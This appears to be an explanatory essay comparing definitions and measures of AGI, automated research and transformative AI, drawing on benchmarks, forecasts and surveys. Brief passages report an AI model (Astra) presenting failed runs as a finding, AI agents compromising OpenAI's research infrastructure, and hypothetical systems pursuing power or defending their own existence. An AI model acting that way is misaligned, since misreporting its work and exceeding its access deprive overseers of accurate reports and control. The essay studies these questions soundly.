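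The ten-ability score partly avoids this problem by testing each ability separately, so a high score in mathematics does not count towards memory. It works as a checklist of things that people can do, even if machine abilities are not organised like human ones. But some items are hard to interpret. Speed, for example, counts for as much as reasoning and includes reaction time and the accurate movement of a mouse pointer, so a faster computer could raise a system's AGI score without enabling it to solve any new problems.

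Memory raises a similar difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure underlying abilities because a system can complete a broader task by using one ability to compensate for a weakness in another. A tester could count Astra's searchable notes either as memory or as a way of compensating for a lack of memory.

### Whether a list can be complete

No list of human abilities covers everything people would expect of an AGI. The ten-ability list deliberately leaves out touch and movement, and it has no separate category for knowing when to ask for help, which Morris and colleagues consider essential. In Epoch's tests, Astra failed to judge its own work when it presented its failed runs as a finding. A system could score well on most of the ten abilities and still make this mistake. Google DeepMind has since published its own ten-domain list, with a $200,000 competition for new evaluations,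 according to Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026).

Morris and colleagues accept that a full list of tasks is impossible and recommend a "living benchmark" to which testers can keep adding tasks. Failing one ordinary task that people can do is enough to cast doubt on a system's level. If testers keep trying and find only rare or peculiar failures, they can treat the system as general for practical purposes. This is a sensible rule for making decisions, but the result depends on how hard and imaginatively the testers have looked for failures.

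Legg and Hutter avoided the problem of choosing tasks by including all the tasks a computer could represent. Their measure of the intelligence of a system $A$ is

$$\Upsilon(A)=\sum_{e} 2^{-K(e)}\,V(A,e)$$

Here $e$ is an environment, which includes a goal, and $V(A,e)$ is how well the system does in it. $K(e)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments carry more weight. The formula fixes the mix of tasks that Majumdar's average left open, but nobody can calculate the result exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for every environment. The formula also gives weight to countless tasks that nobody will ever care about. A usable measure therefore needs a selection of tasks, and that selection remains open to dispute.

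### Speed of learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded ARC Prize, had a different objection to lists of skills. A developer can buy skill at a known task with enough training data, so skill alone says little about intelligence. In 2019 he defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. In simplified form, for a system that reaches a required level of skill on each task:

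$$\text{intelligence} \;\propto\; \text{average over tasks of}\;\frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}$$

If one program reaches a given standard of chess after ten games and another needs ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition, provided its makers did not build in more knowledge of chess. The difficulty of generalising is how far new situations differ from those the system has already met.

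The ARC-AGI tests put part of this definition into practice. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe them in *ARC Prize 2025* as a measure of how well a system handles new tasks after only a few examples. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, places the system in a game without telling it the rules or the aim. According to ARC Prize, the system has to explore, work out how the game behaves, decide what to aim for, and plan its moves.

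Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose extremely fast. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 in May 2026. In November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These models can plainly learn unfamiliar games, and anyone who objects that AI only repeats what it has seen would have to explain these results.

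However, the scores cover only part of Chollet's definition. ARC Prize counts the moves a system makes within a game, but not the vast amount of text and practice used to train it. Under Chollet's formula, training on similar games would count as experience and lower the system's calculated intelligence, but outsiders do not know how much of this training the developers did.

Astra's result also depended on what it could retain. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with OpenAI's. OpenAI's harness preserved the model's earlier reasoning from one request to the next. The difference supports Fourati's view that a weakness in one ability can hold back others. It also means that a score measures the model and its harness together.

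A system can learn within one game without retaining what it learned. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes how Astra invented its own notation for the unfamiliar games but discarded it afterwards and could not build on it in later tasks. The imaginary system with nine abilities and no lasting memory could likewise have an excellent ARC-AGI-3 score and an AGI score of 90% without retaining anything it learned from one task to the next.

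### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, would drop the word "general" but keep the emphasis on learning. Their co-authors include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. The paper defines superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) as the ability to adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to adapt to useful tasks they cannot do. It proposes measuring SAI by how fast a system acquires new skills.

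Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people seem general only because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he plays badly by the standard of an ordinary chess program. Evolution prepared people for a limited range of tasks, and they excel within it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider a human brain general because it could learn anything a computer could calculate, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

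Both sides can be right, since Hassabis and Musk describe what a brain could learn in principle and Goldfeder and colleagues describe what it can learn in a lifetime. What it can learn in a lifetime matters more for measurement, because every test has a time limit.

Goldfeder and colleagues also expect that, with limited resources, a system that concentrates on one task will beat one that divides its effort, so they would leave protein folding and laundry folding to different AIs. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every possible problem. But those problems include ones with no pattern at all, whereas the tasks people care about have a lot in common. Astra's near-perfect score in research-level mathematics also shows that a general-purpose model can excel at a specialist's task.

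The proposal shares the difficulties of the definitions it would replace. "Any task humans can do" is still an endless list, so testers would have to choose a sample of tasks to measure how fast a system adapts. Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave open what makes a task outside the human range useful. Speed alone can also mislead. A system that picks up passable bookkeeping in an hour and never improves would learn faster than one that takes a week and then outperforms every accountant, even though only the slower one is superhuman.

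### How long the task takes a person

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, suggested in 2023 attaching a length of time to the term "AGI". A system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most mental tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI could recognise objects and spot ungrammatical sentences. A one-hour AGI could sit exams and write short articles, and a one-month AGI could carry out large software projects. The definition replaces the question of whether AGI has arrived with the question of how long a task AI can handle.

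Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly suggest human task length as a rough measure of how complex a goal an AI system can pursue. This is easier to test than most definitions, because researchers can time people on a set of tasks and see which ones the system completes. The measured length still depends on how reliable the system has to be. 虎嗅网 reports that Astra could work independently for 12 hours at 50% reliability but for only 70 minutes at 80%. The 12-hour figure might be useful to a company that can check every result, but a company that can't might need more than 80% reliability.

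Ngo's definition also requires more than completing such tasks, because a t-AGI has to beat most experts at most kinds of mental task. A single value of *t* is hard to defend when capability is uneven, as with the gap between Astra's mathematics and its research articles. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because a calculator can instantly do a long multiplication that would take a person all day.

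Ngo extended the idea to groups, so that a system could also count as better than a given number of experts working together for a given time. The extension can describe systems far above human level.

### One person or a research field

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, distinguishes AGI from artificial superintelligence (ASI) by the size of the human group used for comparison. It uses the Legg-Hutter measure as background to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum. It informally defines AGI as a system with roughly the intelligence of one person, at the human median on most mental tasks. Because current models already exceed people in many respects, Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks.

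They equate this with "Competent AGI" in the levels of Morris and colleagues, but the two standards differ. The median person cannot translate Chinese poetry, write software or read an X-ray, so a system could match that person even if it could barely do any of the three. A Competent AGI would have to match the median translator, programmer and radiologist on most such tasks. Astra has a much stronger claim to be AGI when compared with the median person than when compared with the median specialist.

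Genewein and colleagues require ASI to surpass large groups of experts in virtually every field, so a system that could prove any theorem but not negotiate a treaty would not qualify. The top level defined by Morris and colleagues is less demanding, because a system only has to outperform every individual. Genewein and colleagues compare ASI with groups partly because a single ASI could consist of millions of copies working together.

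They also noticed that the human standard rises as people get better tools. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI on any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. The report therefore says that an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and should do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Nobody could assemble that group for a test, so the definition is more useful for describing scenarios than for deciding whether a particular system qualifies. But fixing the date of the technology solves a problem that affects every comparison with people, including the percentiles of Morris and colleagues, who don't specify whether the human performers may use AI.

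## Naming the capability that matters instead of AGI

Even a perfect measure of AGI would leave some important questions open. For example, a health ministry worried about engineered viruses wants to know whether an AI system could help someone make one, and the ministry can learn almost nothing about that from the system's working memory or its speed with a mouse pointer. Some forecasters and safety researchers therefore name the capability that matters instead of asking whether a system is AGI.

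The argument has four premises:

1. A term used in a forecast or a policy should group together the systems that share the consequence at issue.
2. That consequence follows from particular capabilities.
3. Those capabilities can arrive in a system that is not fully general.
4. Testers can check for them earlier than they can check for AGI.

If these claims are true, forecasts and rules should name the capabilities that matter. A rule that applied only to AGI would not cover a specialised program that could design dangerous viruses, but it would cover a general system that could not help design them.

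Some evidence suggests that the choice of term affects policy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites 2024 wargames in which participants acted out decisions about an imagined crisis. The policies they recommended varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

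Consequences depend on how a system is deployed as well as on its capabilities. A system that can break into a power grid does no damage on a computer with no outside connection. Knowing a system's capabilities is therefore enough to warn about what could happen, but not to predict that harm will occur.

Forecasters have had a similar debate about which event to predict. Ideally, the event would matter, be concrete, and depend only on the AI, not on the state of the world around it. AGI is not very concrete. "High-level machine intelligence", the survey term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, is clearer, but it may come after most of the events people need to prepare for. Some of these forecasters would rather know the order of the earlier capabilities and the time between them than a single date for the last one.

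### PASTA

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed the name "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA. It means AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Sarma and colleagues count it among the first attempts to treat automated research as a threshold. Karnofsky apologised for the acronym in a footnote, and one reader thought "R&D automation" would be easier to pitch to newcomers.

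To develop a vaccine, people choose a disease, read earlier studies, propose a design, plan and run trials, make sense of the failures and work out how to manufacture the vaccine. PASTA would have to take over all these steps. Karnofsky imagined some AIs writing papers or designing manufacturing processes, others checking papers for originality and errors, and "manager" AIs dividing up the work. Developers could use the checkers' verdicts to train better writing AIs.

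The word "all" matters because any step left to people can hold up the rest. Suppose that research needs its various tasks in fixed proportions, that AI does a share $a$ of them instantly, and that the same number of people do the remainder. Research then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

Automating half the work doubles the speed of research, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. Human labour stops being a limit only when the automated share $a$ reaches 1. Real gains would be smaller, since experiments take time and need equipment.

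Karnofsky counted a collection of systems as PASTA because his concern was the shortage of minds that can produce new ideas. A group of specialised programs could end that shortage as well as a single program could, even if none of them could do research alone. Most tests of AGI score one system at a time, so they could miss such a group.

Karnofsky expected PASTA to cause explosive progress through a feedback loop. The systems would find cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems, which would then produce more ideas. Today's computers also contribute to research, but people remain the bottleneck, and the human population grows slowly. The loop would not require any system to redesign its own intelligence, as long as the systems were as good as people at building more PASTA systems. He therefore thought PASTA could be "transformative AI", with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution.

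Karnofsky wrote that he was partly trying to get rid of "unnecessary baggage" in the debate over artificial general intelligence. He thought this century could be the most important in history even without AGI, and that something narrower would be "plenty". He did not list the baggage, but his argument works whether or not the machines are conscious, can do every human job or combine all their abilities in one system. The worry about control still applies to narrower systems. He gave the example of a system that succeeds in training whenever it gains control of more electric power, and then pursues electric power for its own sake.

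Others have chosen related goals. The Nobel Turing Challenge, proposed in 2016, is to build an AI that can make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. FutureHouse, a non-profit founded in 2023, is trying to build an "AI Scientist" that generates hypotheses, reviews the literature and directs experiments. A prizewinning discovery would be easier to recognise than PASTA, but a system could make one while people still did most of the surrounding work, so it would be weaker evidence that science was about to accelerate.

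### Two imagined systems

Suppose one AI, the research system, can carry out every step of research in every science but fails at ordinary adult tasks such as following the plot of a film, planning a family dinner or noticing that a friend is upset. Another AI, the everyday system, matches the median adult at every mental task but cannot do expert research.

| Term | Research system | Everyday system |
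|---|---|---|
| PASTA | Yes | No |
| AGI as the median person's ability at most mental tasks | No | Yes |
| AGI by the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, a well-educated adult | No | Nearly |
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | Probably not | No |

The charter's definition fits neither system well. Research is a small part of the economy, so the research system would not outperform people at most valuable work. The everyday system would only equal the median adult, who is less skilled at most jobs than the people who do them.

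The research system would probably change the world more. It could speed up medicine, energy and weapons development at once, and it could investigate its own weaknesses. One of the first things it develops might be an AI that understands films and dinner parties. But the research system would not count as AGI under a definition based on the median person, so a forecast that AGI in that sense would arrive in a given year could be wrong even if science began to accelerate that year.

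The everyday system might still affect jobs more at first. A company could run a million copies of it day and night, and many clerical workers could lose their jobs without any scientific advance. A labour ministry would then need a term that covers the everyday system, which "PASTA" does not. The best name therefore depends on which consequence is being discussed.

The contrast also assumes that the everyday system has limited opportunities to learn. If it could learn as an adult does, its developers might give thousands of copies the equivalent of a science degree and turn some into researchers. The system would still not be PASTA when it first passed the adult tests, but it could later become part of one.

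### Automating AI research

Some later terms narrow PASTA to a single field. Hendrycks and colleagues define "recursive AI" as AI that can carry out the whole cycle of AI research and development, and produce markedly more advanced AI, without human input. A system that could do this but knew no chemistry would be recursive AI but not yet PASTA. It might soon lead to PASTA if its successors were good enough at the other sciences. Hendrycks and colleagues say that such strategically important types of AI can arrive before or after AGI.

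The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a still narrower milestone called the Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The test doesn't require a list of every programming task, because the company's preference reflects the overall value of the AI's work. But no company will face exactly that choice, so outsiders would have to infer which option it would prefer.

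In the same update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. By that forecast, a government that aimed to be ready by mid-2028 would have an even chance of being too late.

The project originally based its forecasts on the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete. It was unclear what length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any would, so the forecasters added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes programmers $u$ times as fast, the simplest version assumes that the gain, $u-1$, doubles at regular intervals of $d$ months:

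$$u(t)-1=(u_0-1)\,2^{t/d}$$

Kokotajlo estimated in 2026 that programmers at AI companies were already twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. At that rate, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in about 21 months.

However, the current speed-up is uncertain. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. With the other two numbers unchanged, a current speed-up of 4 would put the milestone about 13 months away, and one of 1.2 about 33 months away. Naming the capability lets readers see where the forecasts differ, but there is still no reliable measurement of the current speed-up.

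The project has also kept a general milestone, "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), defined as an AI that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its forecasters mean TED-AI when they write "AGI", and they use the Automated Coder as an earlier milestone on the way to it.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

In October 2025 OpenAI announced dated goals of this kind. Altman wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* reported that the later system could complete larger research projects on its own.

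OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the intern goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is much easier to examine than Brockman's about the "AGI era", because OpenAI specified the kind of task, its length and the role people play.

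According to the company's data, by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of work by an AI system that can act on its own. But more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. This fits a definition that includes human direction, though it suggests an intern who needs a lot of supervision.

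Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and published the result. It proposed judging the company by whether better models arrive faster than before. That check would be more independent, but the pace would also depend on how much computing power OpenAI had bought.

OpenAI's definition also leaves out reliability, since it requires a system that "can" carry out the tasks but does not say how often it must succeed. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI reported in November that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Whether an employer could call such a system an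 intern depends on how much failure the employer would tolerate.

OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is more ambitious, but the company could meet it without building recursive AI. Fortune (2026) reports that the automated researcher would be able to set its own research questions. OpenAI says the researcher would work under human supervision, whereas recursive AI needs no human input. OpenAI also says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

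### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic has measured automation by degree instead of announcing that it had crossed a threshold. In September 2026, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the company based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

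A percentage can show change that a yes-or-no term hides. If Anthropic had reported only whether it had recursive AI, the answer would have been "no" in both February and August. Sarma and colleagues similarly suggest that once AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research, governments could rethink plans that assume slow progress. Anthropic's figure is about half that, although one company's estimate of what Claude "leads" may not match their idea of substantial automation.

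AI's share of the work on a project depends on what is counted. Sarma and colleagues produced their own report with three AI models, which wrote most of the text, but people made most of the important decisions. They supplied the outline, judged what was relevant and corrected mistakes, including references to papers that did not exist.

AI's share of the work also differs from how much it speeds the work up. Under the formula for PASTA, fully automating 26% of research would make it only about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic's situation is more complicated, because people supervise the work Claude leads and Claude also helps with the rest. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

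Anthropic has tested research judgement separately. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions, and the company compared its choices with those of human researchers. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. This test is more informative than a count of lines of code, because a researcher can write a lot of code and discover nothing if they keep choosing poor next steps.

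### Capability thresholds in safety frameworks

The largest AI companies already use named capabilities to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Sarma and colleagues list OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each sets thresholds for specific dangerous capabilities, such as serious help with cyberattacks, and links them to extra protection, whether or not the model counts as AGI. Anthropic's policy also treats the ability to do AI research autonomously as a threshold.

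OpenAI applied its framework to Astra before releasing the model. On 7 August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities, so it required researchers to run the model in more secure environments. It could do this without deciding whether Astra was AGI. Astra later fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. This is good evidence that a capability can become dangerous in a system that falls short of people in other ways, and that developers can test for it in time to act.

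The same case shows a limit of thresholds that apply to one model at a time. In the week after the new restrictions, the computing power OpenAI gave to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models of Astra's class fell by a further 59.2%. OpenAI reports that this computing power rose by 17.2% for other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The restriction changed which models the researchers worked on but hardly reduced the total amount of this training.

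### Whether automated research requires generality

Besides calculating and running experiments, scientists decide which surprising results deserve a month of work, notice when a colleague has misunderstood a question, and persuade hospitals to share their records. A system that could do all of this might be close to general, in which case PASTA would arrive no earlier than AGI. Karnofsky expected research AIs to acquire generic human abilities, such as learning from textbooks and brainstorming.

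This is a serious problem for the claim that full PASTA can arrive without full generality. The usual reply is that research uses only some human abilities, and different systems can supply them. A physicist who can't plan a dinner can still make discoveries. But the abilities that research uses may be the hardest to automate. At OpenAI, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what coding agents wrote in August 2026, and people decided which ideas to pursue.

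The objection applies less to partial automation. If AI did 90% of the work and people did the 10% that needed broad judgement, research could in principle still go up to ten times as fast. METR's *AGI*, a briefing on definitions and impacts, says that systems short of AGI could substantially automate AI research. Governments would therefore have reason to track research automation even if full automation required AGI.

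### What "all the human activities" includes

Karnofsky's definition is also vague. The human activities that speed up science could include washing glassware, raising money and volunteering for drug trials, so someone could always dispute that PASTA had arrived by pointing to a task that people still did. He also did not say how much faster progress would have to become.

Forecasters can be more specific within a single field. OpenAI sorted its agents' work using a list from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing it, building the code and data, running the experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. A forecaster can ask when AI will do each phase without help and how reliably. The same exercise would be harder for all of science, because biologists and astronomers do such different things.

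The remaining vagueness does less harm than the vagueness of "AGI". Two people might disagree about whether washing glassware counts, but both would expect science to speed up if AI replaced every scientist and people still washed the glassware. People who disagree about AGI often don't share an expectation like this.

### Training to the test

Once a test has a name and a prize, developers have a reason to train for it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that companies sometimes "juice" their results by training on questions very similar to those in the test. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between the best models within two years of release.

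AI has progressed rapidly on CORE-Bench, for example, which tests whether an AI can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and solved almost the whole benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing a finding is easier than making one, though. Anthropic also says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

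Testers can reword questions, keep some secret and replace them often. Sarma and colleagues recommend that organisations outside the leading laboratories do this continuously. Tests of AGI have the same weakness, so this weakness is no reason to prefer that term. But a narrow test is easier to train for than a broad one, and a high score on it is more likely to mislead if nobody checks the system on real work.

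Safety thresholds create the opposite incentive, because a company that must add expensive safeguards when a model can do something dangerous has a reason to test it lightly or interpret the results in its own favour. To its credit, OpenAI restricted Astra on preliminary evidence, but it also set the threshold and judged the evidence itself. Outside testers are therefore at least as important for dangerous capabilities as for impressive ones.

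### Dangers outside the named capability

A government that watched only for recursive AI could miss a system that helped someone start a pandemic. Hendrycks and colleagues address this by naming several types of AI. Pandemic AI can design and produce dangerous new pathogens, cyberwarfare AI can carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure, and self-sustaining AI can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence. A system could have any one of these abilities without the others.

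A longer list helps only with dangers someone has thought of. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It acted because of what the agents had done, not because a model had crossed one of its capability thresholds. Developers therefore need to watch how systems behave as well as test what they can do.

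Some dangers may also come from a combination of abilities. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, defines "full" AGI as a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. It could do roughly all human intellectual tasks without help, as well as top experts or better, and could learn new skills and transfer them to new fields. Aguirre notes that no individual has this kind of intelligence, which he compares to that of a large group of top experts.

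A system can have only one or two of the three properties, as AlphaFold and driverless cars do. Aguirre favours "tool AI", which supports human decisions and stays under guaranteed control.

His definition suits the question of when AI could replace or overpower people across the board, but it would be a poor trigger for any other rule. The imagined research system doesn't meet it because it isn't general enough, and the everyday system doesn't meet it because it lacks expertise, although either could change the world. Aguirre partly avoids this problem by naming lower grades separately, such as "expert-competitive" general-purpose AI, which performs most tasks at an expert's level but with limited autonomy.

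People in online discussions of AI risk have also looked for a name for AI that keeps learning, has its own goals and acts on them. One of them argued that people who aren't worried about AI tend to imagine a tool, while those who are imagine something more like a new intelligent species, and that they misunderstand each other because "AGI" is used for both. The suggestions included "sapient AI", "parahuman AGI" and "self-aware AGI", but the person who collected them found a flaw in each. Another participant proposed listing a system's abilities instead, such as acting without a prompt, obtaining more computing power or retraining itself.

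## Defining advanced AI by its effects on work, profit and society

Some forecasters, companies and campaigners define advanced AI by its results, such as faster economic growth, the automation of all work or a sum of profit, because a machine that can do a job isn't always used to do it. These definitions are close to what a finance minister planning pensions for 2045 needs to know, which is how many people will still be earning wages and contributing to pensions. Capability tests provide only part of that information. But results also depend on prices, laws and habits, and some become clear only after the time to prepare has passed.

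### Transformative AI

The best-known term of this kind is "transformative AI", which came out of Open Philanthropy's search for causes to fund. In 2016 the foundation was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority and wanted to compare AI's possible effects with the most important events in history. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

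The definition requires neither consciousness nor a full set of human abilities. Karnofsky wanted a broader term than "AGI" or "superintelligence" because AI could change the world through a few fields alone. One of his examples is surveillance, which could advance greatly if machines could interpret masses of data that now need human analysts. Judging AI by its economic role is a much older idea. According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines that could take over any human function in an organisation, and in 1965 he discussed their impact in purely economic terms.

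Karnofsky thought his rough definition left too much to judgement, so he added a detailed one. AI would count as transformative if it met any of these conditions:

- It can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, without help and at about the cost of employing people.
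- It is itself the main driver of the transition, for example as an autonomous weapon or a surveillance system.

The second condition is a capability-based definition with a price limit. A government could test for it before anyone lost a job. Its list of jobs dates from 2016, so it avoids Togelius's objection that the list of valuable tasks keeps changing. The other two conditions depend on what historians later decide. In 1780, for example, an engineer who could measure the power of a steam engine still could not have certified that an industrial revolution was under way.

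Defining AI by its effects makes forecasts hard to score. In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. If a company builds such a system in 2035 and the economic upheaval follows in the 2040s, the system will have arrived within his 20 years, but nobody will be able to confirm in 2036 that it was transformative.

Other writers used the term for changes of very different sizes. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) found that some meant an effect like that of electricity, while others meant something more drastic. Open Philanthropy published a note stressing that it meant an extremely large change, larger than what people usually mean by a "4th industrial revolution".

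One way to fix the size is to name a growth rate. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, notes that the earlier revolutions multiplied economic growth many times over. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy reasoned that transformative AI would raise the growth of the world economy from 2–3% a year to about 20–30%, if people used it wherever it was profitable. An economy that grows at a yearly rate $g$ doubles in

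$$T=\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. At 3% growth that takes about 23 years, and at 30% it takes less than three.

The condition about profitable use lets a system count as transformative even if a ban or a slow bureaucracy keeps anyone from using it. But it also means that growth statistics can't settle whether a system qualifies. Cotra also described a system that would be enough to have a transformative effect, a "virtual professional" that can do most remote jobs, and testers could check for those abilities directly.

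### Machines that outdo human workers

"High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) has had two meanings. In a 2014 survey of researchers, which Karnofsky cited with major reservations, it meant AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Later surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, set a much higher standard: "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The same surveys define "full automation of labour" as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Respondents to both questions are told to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore advantages that come simply from being human, such as being allowed to sit on a jury.

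The "replacement AI" of Hendrycks and colleagues is similar, but it only has to outdo people at *almost* all tasks, so a system can qualify even if it falls short on one. The name suggests that people have lost their jobs, although the definition doesn't require any employer to use the system.

All three terms include a price, so they mix capability with effect. An excellent machine translator does not qualify if it costs twice as much as a person. If computer chips then become much cheaper, the same machine qualifies with no change in its ability. If human translators accept lower pay, the machine could become the more expensive option again. This makes the terms inconvenient for measuring progress in AI, but employers compare costs in the same way when deciding whom to hire.

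Definitions of AGI can set different price limits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that defined AGI as a commercially available system able to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and it may cost up to five times as much as human labour.

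Suppose one group of machines can do every job better than any person but costs three times as much as human workers. Another group can do the same at a tenth of what human workers cost, but every government has banned its use.

| Term | Expensive machines | Banned machines |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI, rough definition | Possibly | Not while the ban holds |
| HLMI | No | Yes |
| Full automation of labour | No | Yes |
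| Replacement AI | No | Yes |
| AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey | Yes | No |

If machines could do people's jobs but were banned, a finance minister would want to know about them, because millions of jobs could disappear soon after one government lifted its ban. The minister would get that warning from a report that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists, but not from one that used the rough definition of transformative AI. However, the existence of HLMI doesn't show whether people are losing work today.

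### Tasks by 2047, jobs by 2116

AI Impacts has found that small differences in wording can move a forecast by decades. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15% according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. Each of these years is the point at which the average of the respondents' probabilities reaches 50%, although people often call it a median.

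The gap was not new. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had already reported it in the first round of the survey, and the journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in October 2025, gives the figures for all three rounds:

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
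| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it seems that they can also do every occupation, so full automation should be feasible no later than HLMI. For any year $t$, this means

$$P(\text{full automation by } t)\;\geq\;P(\text{HLMI by } t)$$

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that, in the raw survey data, the typical respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years but full automation only a 10% chance within 50.

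Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions differ by 69 years. The questions may frame the same event differently. They also differ in that only the question about HLMI told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That difference can hardly explain the gap unless many researchers expected a disruption lasting decades.

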